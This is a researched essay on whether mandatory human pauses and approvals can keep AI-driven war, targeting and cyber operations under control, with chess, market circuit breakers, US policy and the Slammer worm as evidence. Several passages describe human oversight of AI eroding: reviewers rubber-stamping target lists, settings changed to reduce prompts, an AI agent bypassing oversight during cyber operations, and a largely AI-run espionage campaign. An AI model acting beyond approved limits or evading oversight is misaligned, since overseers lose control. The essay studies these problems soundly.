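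Draws are also common outside the finals. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts them at around 98% of games in many tournaments. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, helped organise a trial that began in November 2025 of a new tie-break, which gives more credit for a draw to the side with more material left on the board. The federation's rules offer another tie-break, which rewards players for correctly predicting their opponents' moves.

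When draws are this common, an advised player almost never loses to another advised player. The two may still differ in skill, because a strong engine can hold a draw from most positions for whoever is using it. A brilliant planner and someone who copies all the engine's moves could both draw every game.

### What does the player still add?

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, believes that people still matter. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he accepts that engines are better at tactics but finds them weak at long-term planning when the pawn structure is fixed, especially in the transition from the opening to the middlegame. He says that in the games he discusses, a person came up with the new opening moves and slow manoeuvres, and a computer checked them.

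That may have been true of those games, but such ideas now rarely produce a win. If human planning gave a reliable edge, somebody should have won a game with it in the last two finals, and nobody has. Edwards himself describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. As late as 1996, when engines were too weak to matter much, he won a major tournament with nine more wins than losses.

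Other players are blunter. In a forum discussion, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one expected that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. On that view, the person adds only a chance of error. It is hard to establish how much players contribute, because they don't publish what their engines recommended before each decision. The federation still asks for human understanding when an official has to decide the result of an unfinished game. A player who claims a win usually has to explain the plan, and an engine's numerical score alone is typically not enough.

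### When there is no time to ask

Faster chess leaves much less time for advice. The table is based on a 40-move game with no time added during play, and on the earlier figures of eight seconds for a hurried approval and 233 seconds for a careful check. Those figures came from people supervising AI agents, so they are only a rough guide to chess.

| Type of game | Time for each player | Average time per move | Hurried approval | Careful check |
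|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 1 minute | 1.5 seconds | No | No |
| Blitz | 3 minutes | 4.5 seconds | No | No |
| Rapid | 15 minutes | 22.5 seconds | Yes | No |
| Classical | 90 minutes | 135 seconds | Yes | No |
| Correspondence | 200 days | 5 days | Yes | Yes |

A blitz player could copy an engine's moves without thinking about them, but would then only be carrying out the machine's decisions, more slowly than it could. Officers who approve targets under time pressure face a similar choice between checking and keeping up. Even a classical game, which can last most of a day, is too short to check every move carefully, although a player could do so for the few positions that need it.

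People have also played faster games with help from engines. Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer but makes the decisions. A tournament in 2004 let teams consult anyone and anything within the time limit. Engines were much weaker then, so a person could contribute more.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have set people with AI advice against an autonomous system under a shared time limit. Chess would be an easy place to start. One group of players could receive an engine's advice while playing against the same engine, at ten seconds, four minutes and a day per move. A second group would have to play whatever the engine recommended. The difference between the groups' results at each speed would measure what human judgement adds or takes away. Because engines draw so often, the games would have to start from unbalanced positions, with each side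 playing both colours.

### Unaided and advised players

Slowing the machine helps a person without an adviser only if that person's judgement is already close to the machine's. In 2019, fewer than 200 of the 90,000 ranked StarCraft players met that condition, and probably fewer do now. Evidence from chess suggests that a stricter limit would not help the rest, because weaker players lose even when the machine has to wait for each of their moves.

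An advised player has better prospects if the time limit is long enough. At five days per move, people with engines compete evenly with opponents who may be doing little more than relaying an engine's choices. This is indirect evidence that an actor using a machine only for advice could keep up with an autonomous rival at that pace. But a chess player can fall back on a draw, while a fund or an army may have no equivalent. A small misjudgement that still leaves a chess game drawn could lose money in a market.

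The draws also suggest that the person contributes little to the result. A correspondence chess player who let the engine choose every move would probably score about the same and save years of work. So even if a speed limit makes an actor that uses machines only for advice fully competitive, its rivals may still have a reason to automate, which is to avoid the expense of employing people.

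## Proposals for a mandatory human pause in war

A few soldiers and scholars have proposed a version of the trading halt for war, mainly to stop fighting that neither side meant to start. Correspondence chess players can take days over a move because a server keeps the clock for both of them, but armies have no equivalent, and no commander can make the enemy wait.

### What a flash war would be

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares the danger of such weapons to the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. In a flash war, one side's automated weapons would respond to a movement or a shot, the other side's would respond to that, and the fighting could grow into a battle before any commander understood how it began. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018),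 he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that markets use in such moments.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that there is no way to "call timeout" in a war. He finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how to put one into practice. Competition pushes armies toward greater speed. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

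Armed forces already leave some decisions to machines. Since at least the 1980s, they have had air defences with automatic modes for attacks in which several missiles arrive at once and the crew has no time to deal with each. Once a person switches the mode on, the system finds and shoots down the missiles by itself. Crews have rarely used these modes in war, and there have been accidents, as in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

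Scharre expects the automated part of war to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along a whole front and commanders only adjust the swarms' general instructions. The Pentagon is already reorganising around drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for unmanned weapons should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission statement emphasises scale and low cost but doesn't mention how much the weapons should decide for themselves.

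### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

The most detailed proposal comes from Kyle Brown, who commands an American infantry battalion, the mathematician Julian Gould, and Jesse Hamilton, a lecturer in military ethics who used to trade bonds. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, they argue that putting a person in charge on each side will not prevent runaway escalation. People under time pressure tend to defer to the machine, and when they do step in, they may add to the confusion. The authors want a mechanism that stops both sides at once:

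1. Governments would agree on an index of escalation. It could include growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.
2. They would set a threshold for the index.
3. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. If the index passed the threshold, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons, and by the AI systems that advise commanders, on all sides.
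4. Surveillance and reconnaissance systems would keep running, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

The proposal doesn't specify how long a pause would last, who would calculate the index or how fighting would resume. It's also unclear whether soldiers could keep firing manually controlled weapons. If they could, the breaker would resemble Korea's sidecar, which stops basket-trading programs while other trading continues. The breaker would then favour an army that uses AI only for advice, so the countries with the most autonomous weapons would have the least reason to sign.

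Brown and his co-authors accept that nobody controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its market. They hope a treaty could take the exchange's place, and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. But the design of the pause would have problems even if every country complied with the treaty.

### Measuring a war as it happens

The components suggested for the index change slowly, because bringing in more troops, opening a new front or introducing another type of weapon takes hours or days. A flash war could begin among drones that both sides have already deployed, on an existing front and with the usual weapons. Thousands of them could destroy one another within a minute while the index barely moved. The index would have to include a faster-changing measure, such as strikes per second.

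Someone would then have to count the strikes. An exchange can count every order because traders send their orders to it. Each army knows what it has fired but can only estimate what the enemy has fired, and it loses sensors as the battle goes on. If each side's software relied only on that side's data, one side's weapons might pause while the other's continued. Sharing data would solve that problem but would reveal each side's positions to the other, and each side would have a reason to under-report its own attacks.

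The proposal describes the trigger in two ways, as a conflict that has become too intense and as one that is escalating too quickly. An aggressor can stay below a limit on speed by escalating steadily. If the intensity index may rise by at most 50% an hour, an attacker can increase it by 40% every hour, and after five hours the fighting is more than five times as intense (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4). A limit on intensity would catch this, but it would also stop a country from defending itself against any large invasion for as long as the invasion continued.

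Brown and his co-authors reply that designers could make the index sensitive to subtler kinds of aggression. This would deal with tactics that somebody had anticipated, but the aggressor's own weapons would have to contain the formula, so the aggressor could study it and look for tactics it misses. Frankfurt's exchange can keep the width of its price bands secret from traders, but the threshold in a treaty of this kind could hardly be kept secret from the countries that had agreed on it.

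### Striking just before the pause

A circuit breaker could help a slower side that is taken by surprise. For example, if an army loses ten drones a second until its commanders order a reply, and they need 60 seconds to do so, it would lose 600 drones. A breaker that stopped the fighting after ten seconds would limit the loss to 100 and give the commanders time to think.

But an attacker that knows about the breaker will plan for those ten seconds. If it sends enough weapons to destroy 60 drones a second, it can still destroy 600 before the pause begins. This is the military version of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. Traders who rush may get a poor price, but an army that strikes early may destroy the forces that would have struck back.

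The pause protects whatever the attacker gained just before it began. If the attacker's troops have just seized a bridge, they can dig in while the defender's autonomous weapons wait. Missiles launched before the pause keep flying. The defender may be able to shoot them down, if interceptors count as defensive, but cannot attack the launchers.

The paper suggests letting defenders respond proportionately during a pause. That would reduce the harm to them, but the software would have to identify the defender, and governments that go to war commonly claim self-defence. Governments would also have a reason to exploit any exemption. When the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha exempted some market makers from its delay, the fastest of them gained most.

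They also reply that a defender's short-term losses are worth accepting if the pause keeps a skirmish from becoming a wider war. This is reasonable if the skirmish began by accident, because both governments would probably welcome an excuse to stop. It is much less convincing for a planned invasion, where the attacker may want the limited gain that the pause would protect. Their examples are Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan, both of which would be deliberate attacks unless the alarm was false.

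Ending the pause would also be dangerous. War has nothing like the auction that usually ends a trading halt. If both sides knew when the pause would end, an autonomous force could fire within a hundredth of a second of that moment. It could also spend the whole pause choosing targets, because the surveillance systems that the proposal leaves running include those that find targets.

An advice-only army could use its own AI in the same way, but its officers would still have to approve the results. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took 233 seconds to check an AI agent's answer. An officer who spent that long on each target could finish only three in a 15-minute pause. Negotiators could instead require both commanders to agree before fighting resumed, but then either commander could prolong the pause by refusing, which would suit whoever had just gained ground.

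### Decision time and travel time

A pause can make two sides more equal only if thinking takes up much of their decision cycle. In many kinds of war, moving takes far longer. Travel time works like the equal delay in the earlier arithmetic. If a weapon or force takes τ seconds to arrive, the ratio of the human's cycle to the machine's is

(h + τ)/(m + τ).

The table again uses h = 60 seconds for the human and m = 0.01 seconds for the machine. The travel times are rough illustrations, and the ratio assumes each side waits for one move to arrive before making the next.

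| Move | Travel time | Machine moves per human move |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks a target below it | 1 second | 60 |
| Rocket flies a short distance | 1 minute | 2 |
| Missile flies between continents | 30 minutes | 1.03 |
| Ships cross 160 km of sea | 6 hours | 1.003 |

An advice-only commander is badly outpaced in the drone fight, and a minimum interval of 60 seconds between attacks would reduce the speed ratio from 60:1 to 1:1. The same interval would change almost nothing for a fleet at sea, because the commander's minute of thought is not what slows the fleet down.

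When travel time matters most, a pause changes who arrives first. If an attacker's reinforcements are two hours from a disputed town and the defender's are five hours away, a three-hour pause that stops all shooting but allows movement lets the attacker's reinforcements reach the town without a fight. If the distances were reversed, the same pause would favour the defender. The effect is the same whether people or machines make the decisions.

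A weapon's travel time can also limit how long a human has to decide. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. If a ship's crew first detects it at that distance and needs 60 seconds to approve an interceptor, the approval comes too late. An agreed pause would not help, because the missile is already in the air.

### What American policy requires

Governments have not adopted anything like a battlefield circuit breaker, but they have policies on human control. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version to November 2012.

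The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgement and does not require a person to approve each attack, although War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement.

The directive does require two extra reviews for some autonomous weapons, which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces start to use it. These reviews can take as long as needed, but they are finished before any battle starts.

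Several kinds of weapon don't need the extra reviews. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people. Another covers the defence of deployed military drones. The policy is therefore least strict where a person would find it hardest to keep up. It doesn't cover cyber operations.

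The directive's one rule about time requires a weapon to finish its attack within the period and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Human approval therefore expires, which prevents a weapon from acting long after the situation has changed, but the rule doesn't make the weapon wait before acting.

These provisions may have changed since. On 5 June 2026, the president signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision that shortened testing or left commanders less able to use their judgement.

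CSIS, a think tank in Washington, wants the new definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. This matters for an army whose software only gives advice, because a program that recommends strikes can determine most of what happens in a war even if a person launches every missile.

Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that almost all require some form of human control, but none specifies how much time an operator needs for that control to be a real safeguard.

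### Why approval is not a speed limit

A rule that a person must approve each strike slows an army only as much as the army allows. If n officers each take t seconds per target, they can approve n/t targets per second. Commanders who want to go faster can add officers, have them spend less time on each target, or ask an officer to approve a whole list at once.

A minimum review time would stop officers from rushing, but an army could still approve more strikes by adding officers. If each target needed four minutes, one officer could approve 15 an hour and a hundred officers could approve 1,500. Only a limit on the total number of strikes, or a minimum interval between them, would slow an army however many officers it had. Such a limit would restrict an army with autonomous weapons far more than a rival that uses machines only for advice, and no government has a reason to accept one unless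 its enemies do too.

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* quotes this statement and later ones from China and Russia. China wrote in November 2025 that human beings must take ultimate responsibility. In its report to a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces and that its highest leaders oversee them strictly.

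These pledges require a human to make the decision but set no minimum time for making it. A president who ordered a launch ten seconds after an alarm, on a machine's advice, would still have kept the American pledge. Biden and Xi's statement is still useful because it rules out a system that launches by itself, and neither country has to slow down to comply.

A pause agreed in advance could not stop nuclear missiles already in flight. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so leaders would have only minutes to decide after a warning, according to Scharre. They might feel they had to launch their own missiles before the incoming ones destroyed them in their silos.

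However, countries can gain time on their own. If enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack, its leaders can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Scharre notes that the United States and Russia have built their arsenals with this in mind, although a large first strike would still leave the victim at a severe disadvantage. He also sees a case for using AI to detect launches sooner and more reliably, which would give people more time to decide without anyone having to slow down.

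A few minutes can be enough for a person to recognize a false alarm if they have other information and are willing to doubt the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later put the odds of that at about even.

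Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned itself in this way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that current language models can consider such context and the stakes. Her objection is fair because Scharre's argument applies best to a system that follows fixed rules. One officer's good guess is also weak evidence of what people usually do with the time they have.

### Do people use the time they have?

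In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn statement that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. According to the statement, which was made in a lawsuit against xAI and is quoted by Just Security, that work helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran.

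That is one target every 173 seconds. The statement gives the pace of the strikes but not the time anyone spent on each target, so it doesn't show that people rushed. A single officer approving all of them without a break would have had less than three minutes for each, which is less than a careful check of an AI agent's answer took in the experiment. With 21 officers on duty at all times, each target could have had an hour of one person's attention.

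Just Security also cites reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. If the same number of reviewers did the same work, each target got a tenth of the attention, but if Maven mostly replaced the work of finding targets, reviewers could have spent as long on each as before.

A strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab during this period. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but according to reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. If so, a longer pause would have helped only if the commanders had used it to look at the warnings.

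Accounts of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, describe approval times more directly. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, quote a user who spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". Another officer said 36,000 more targets were waiting.

At 20 seconds each, even a hundred targets take 33 minutes, so this user could have spent much longer on each one unless other duties filled the rest of the day. A backlog of 36,000 would help explain the hurry, since one person would need 200 hours to approve them all at that pace and 2,330 hours at 233 seconds each. These are anonymous accounts from individuals and may not describe how most officers worked, but they fit the hurried approvals in Yan's experiment.

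Deferring to a machine does the most harm when the machine is less accurate than the person checking it. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An analyst who accepted every answer would have been much less accurate than one working without it. AI has improved greatly since those tests, and where a system is now more accurate than its reviewers, deferring to it may reduce errors. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require proof that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained operators.

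Hill and Gerras expect human approval to break down in intense wars. Sensors and autonomous weapons will require decisions faster than people can make them, so a queue will form. Officers will then approve decisions in bundles, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Bundling alone can remove most of the benefit of a careful check, since an officer who spends 233 seconds on a package of 50 strikes has less than five seconds for each.

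Hill and Gerras support this prediction with psychology and the accounts of Lavender, but not with a test. Software users have already behaved similarly under much less pressure, switching on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts. Hill and Gerras also cite an experiment in which people thought job applicants less capable of complex thought and emotion if an algorithm had selected them. It is unknown whether officers would feel the same about people on an AI's target list.

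### The case against waiting

Hill and Gerras conclude that the American plan to keep people in charge of AI-assisted warfare will probably fail. When many weapons have to act together, one late approval makes the next decision out of date, and the delays build up. They think weapons that decide for themselves are probably inevitable. They suggest that an AI designed to limit the risk to people might even make more compassionate choices than a hurried officer whose AI only offers advice.

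Their argument assumes that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. A pause that bound both sides would slow it, and the queue of approvals would shrink. If only one side paused, however, their objections to delay would apply to that side alone. Their critique therefore applies more to human approval without a speed limit than to speed limits themselves.

Waiting can also lead directly to deaths. The clearest case is the crew that needs 60 seconds to stop a missile 50 seconds away, which is why American policy allows automatic defences. Troops under fire face a similar problem if a circuit breaker stops the drones that were protecting them. Brown and his co-authors would leave surveillance running, but surveillance alone can't stop an attack.

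Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He wants people to keep control of killing in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be aiming a rifle or hanging out washing. In 2009 he led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. During a 27-hour firefight, his snipers, machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated an enemy target, so he gave the order to fire, and his platoon wounded two American soldiers.

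He doesn't blame a lack of time. He writes that an AI system might have helped by comparing the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, while leaving the decision to him. An army could adopt that arrangement without the enemy's agreement. The army would still risk being slower than an autonomous rival at close range, where soldiers have the least time to consider a warning.

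## Human approval and delay in cyber operations

Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, but an attack on a computer network can cross the world in a fraction of a second. No rule makes the attacker wait, so a defender who stops to think may lose the network.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers. The researchers' preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), put the number of infected computers at 75,000 or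 more.

The Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, took 37 minutes to double the number of computers it had infected. The table shows how much each worm could spread while one person made a decision.

| Human decision | Growth of Code Red | Growth of Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried approval (8 seconds) | 0.25% | almost double |
| Ordinary decision (60 seconds) | 1.9% | about 130 times |
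| Careful check (233 seconds) | 7.5% | limited only by the supply of victims |

A person could spend several minutes deciding how to respond to the Code Red worm and lose little. If Slammer had infected 100 computers when an engineer saw the alert, it would have infected about 13,000 a minute later. Its growth slowed after roughly three minutes, partly because its traffic had clogged the network. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the traffic alone cut off many sites. Moore and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response had been ineffective.

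Most intruders move more slowly, but they are speeding up. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to a second one on the same network. In its 2026 threat report, the average for 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike has an interest in stressing the speed of such attacks because it sells software that responds to them. By its figures, a person who responds promptly has time for seven careful checks during an average intrusion, but not even for a 60-second decision in the fastest case.

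### Blocking an attack on one's own network

Organisations widely accept automation for this job. Mail filters discard malicious messages, and security software disconnects computers that behave strangely. If the software is wrong, an employee usually loses some work until a technician reconnects the machine. An organisation that otherwise uses AI only for advice can automate this one decision, much as a trader does with IEX's D-Limit orders.

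The organisation also controls its own network and can limit how quickly computers on it make new connections. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed delaying a computer's connections to machines it had not recently contacted, so that it could reach only about one new machine a second. People rarely need to make new connections faster than that, but a worm must do so to spread quickly.

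A rough calculation shows what this could have done to Slammer, which tried internet addresses at random. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable computers, one attempt in 57,000 would find a victim. If each infected computer makes r attempts a second, infections at first double about every

0.69 × 57,000 / r seconds.

The measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies roughly 4,600 attempts a second. At one attempt a second, the worm would have taken about 11 hours to double, and engineers would have had time to discuss what to do.

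But nearly every network would have had to adopt the limit. It mainly protects other people's computers from one's own, so each organisation would bear the burden while others received the benefit. It also does little against an intruder who chooses a few targets carefully.

### Striking back at someone else's

People usually propose a pause for human approval before a counter-attack, which disrupts or breaks into somebody else's computer. The computer an attack comes from often belongs to another victim. The Slammer worm made each infected machine attack others, so a system that automatically disabled its attackers would have shut down thousands of machines whose owners had only failed to install an update.

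Attackers can also create this confusion on purpose. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents, told Wired about a programme called MonsterMind. By his account, it would detect the start of a foreign attack, block it, and possibly fire back with no person involved. Snowden warned that someone in China could make an attack look Russian, and that the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. The public knows of MonsterMind only from Snowden, so it is unclear whether the system could ever strike back. If two countries ran systems that did so automatically, a single forged attack could start a cyber conflict that escalates before people can intervene.

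Delaying a counter-attack does less harm than delaying a defence. Once a network has blocked an attack, a counter-attack mainly makes the next attack harder, and it can still do that a week later. The exception is an attack that the victim can't stop from its own side, such as a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers.

American law has long barred companies from "hacking back" against their attackers. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that critics see this as an unfair limit on the private sector, which holds most of the world's online infrastructure. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have let victims enter an attacker's computers to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or destroy their own stolen files.

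Under the 2017 bill, a company had to notify the FBI and wait for the bureau to acknowledge the message. This was a very weak pause, because an acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived, and an automatic reply might have been enough. A 2025 bill would have revived letters of marque, the licences governments once gave private ships to attack enemies, for use against online criminals. Congress passed none of these bills.

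### PPD-20 and its replacement

The United States has tried both a slower and a faster way of approving cyber attacks. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), from October 2012, covered operations with effects outside the government's own networks. The president had to approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included loss of life, serious damage to property or the economy, serious harm to foreign policy, and significant retaliation against the United States. Other departments could raise objections first. In an emergency, the head of a department could order action without waiting for the president.

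President Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018, according to C4ISRNET's *Trump has scrapped a 2012 policy on when to attack in cyberspace* (2018). Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified, and MeriTalk reports that Congress did not see it for over a year. One person who then read it felt more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

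The memorandum's main feature, which officials have described publicly, is that the president can delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations. Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that whoever receives the authority can make decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. The delegation covers actions that fall short of a use of force and do not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Another Lawfare article points out that nobody outside government knows how strictly the memorandum defines "time-sensitive". A loose definition would let the Pentagon skip the longer review for almost any such action.

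Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that the Defense Department had to develop, review and approve cyber operations at "warp-speed" because the networks and the threats change quickly. *National Security Decision Making in the Age of Technology* (2021) adds that restraint and slow decisions before 2018 had encouraged adversaries instead of deterring them.

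Defenders of PPD-20 answered that its long process made officials consider all the possible consequences of an attack. The same argument was made again when the Biden administration considered giving more weight to other departments, especially the State Department. Representative Mike Gallagher, who co-chaired a commission on cyber strategy, objected in SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized* that involving other agencies in carrying out an operation "risks undermining our national security".

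There is little public evidence of what the faster rule achieved. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, a senior White House official called the new process much quicker, but he was describing his own administration's policy. The government has not published approval times or results that outsiders could compare. The 2021 article that blames restraint also cites the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, as a sign of continuing insecurity. That attack came almost three years after NSPM-13, so quicker decisions clearly didn't solve the problem. It doesn't prove that faster approval failed, however, since there might have been more attacks without it.

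According to public descriptions, PPD-20 and NSPM-13 both specify who must approve an operation but set no minimum time for deliberation. Approval under PPD-20 was slow because several departments had to agree, and NSPM-13 sped it up by reducing their role. Officials could therefore remove the delay without giving the decision to a machine.

### American policy in 2026

The military's rules may be loosening further. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December, citing four unnamed people, that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13. In June 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who heads Cyber Command and the NSA, told a Senate committee that the administration's new cyber strategy gave him "additional operational latitude". In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he also wrote that leading both organisations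 let him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war".

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which oversees the policy review, is changing leaders. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that the Pentagon's chief information officer would take over. Because NSPM-13 is secret, the public may not learn what the review changes.

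The administration has chosen a slower process for private companies. On 12 August 2026 the president ordered a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf. The order, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), puts one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security in charge. They must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company may act. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

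A company that finds it has exceeded its approved limits, such as by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report at once. The departments may also require a deposit of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. These rules make the programme much more restrictive than hacking back. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, compare it to ordinary defence contracting and suggest that the new checks may reflect a need to move more slowly as more people carry out attacks.

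The approval process makes an operation wait for human decisions, but the wait comes before the operation and the approval covers a whole package of planned actions. Once the directors have signed, an AI agent could carry out thousands of steps without further permission, unless the approval forbids it. Cooper and Chertoff warn companies that an agent that bypasses human oversight would be acting outside government supervision, and that the company could then be liable for the damage. Companies may keep people involved during an operation more because of this liability than because of the approval requirement.

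Under the order, officials must also assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This assumption saves time, because the link between criminals and a government is often hard to prove. It also makes a company more likely to attack people who work for a foreign state. Critics quoted by Infosecurity Magazine fear misdirected attacks and escalation.

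The programme is still at an early stage. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the government had not settled how to pay companies or protect them legally. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects companies large enough to make a difference to stay away while the risks are so poorly defined. So there is no record yet of how long the two directors take, or of whether criminals escape while they deliberate.

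### Human approval on the attacker's side

Attackers sometimes keep people in charge too. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work and that human operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They approved the move from examining a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take.

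The operators set these checkpoints themselves, so they could drop them whenever they trusted the software enough. Even with them, the campaign was much faster than a defender who approves each step. If each decision takes 60 seconds, an attacker with six approvals spends six minutes on them in the whole intrusion, while a defender who has to approve 100 separate blocks spends 100 minutes. The defender can close most of that gap by approving the rules in advance and letting software apply them.

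### Disclosure periods

Defenders also benefit from some delays that they don't have to impose on attackers. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately and wait before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker produces a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. This works like an asymmetric delay, since the maker learns of the flaw months before most attackers do.

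Suppose the maker needs f days to write a fix, users need u days to install it, and attackers need a days to exploit a flaw once they know about it. If the finder publishes at once, users are exposed for

f + u − a days.

If the finder waits for the fix before disclosing the flaw, users are exposed for u − a days. With f = 60, u = 20 and a = 5, waiting reduces the exposure from 75 days to 15. Waiting doesn't shorten the time users take to install the fix. It also doesn't help if attackers find the flaw independently, because users then have no warning for as long as the finder keeps quiet.

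Users can waste the time they have to protect their computers before an attack. When the Slammer worm appeared, tens of thousands of computers still lacked a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

Attackers now leave defenders much less time after a flaw is published. On 29 November 2025, a researcher reported a serious flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The developers published a fix on 3 December, and Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaw within hours. In the formula, a had fallen to a fraction of a day. The four days of secrecy gave the developers time to write the fix, but an organisation that needed a week of meetings to approve an update was exposed for most of that week.

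### Early access to the strongest models

AI companies have begun to create a similar head start by giving defenders their most capable models first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similarly capable models.

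Some of them used the time well, including Mozilla, which later that month released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla can write a fix itself and send it to most users automatically, so u is short and few people have to make a decision.

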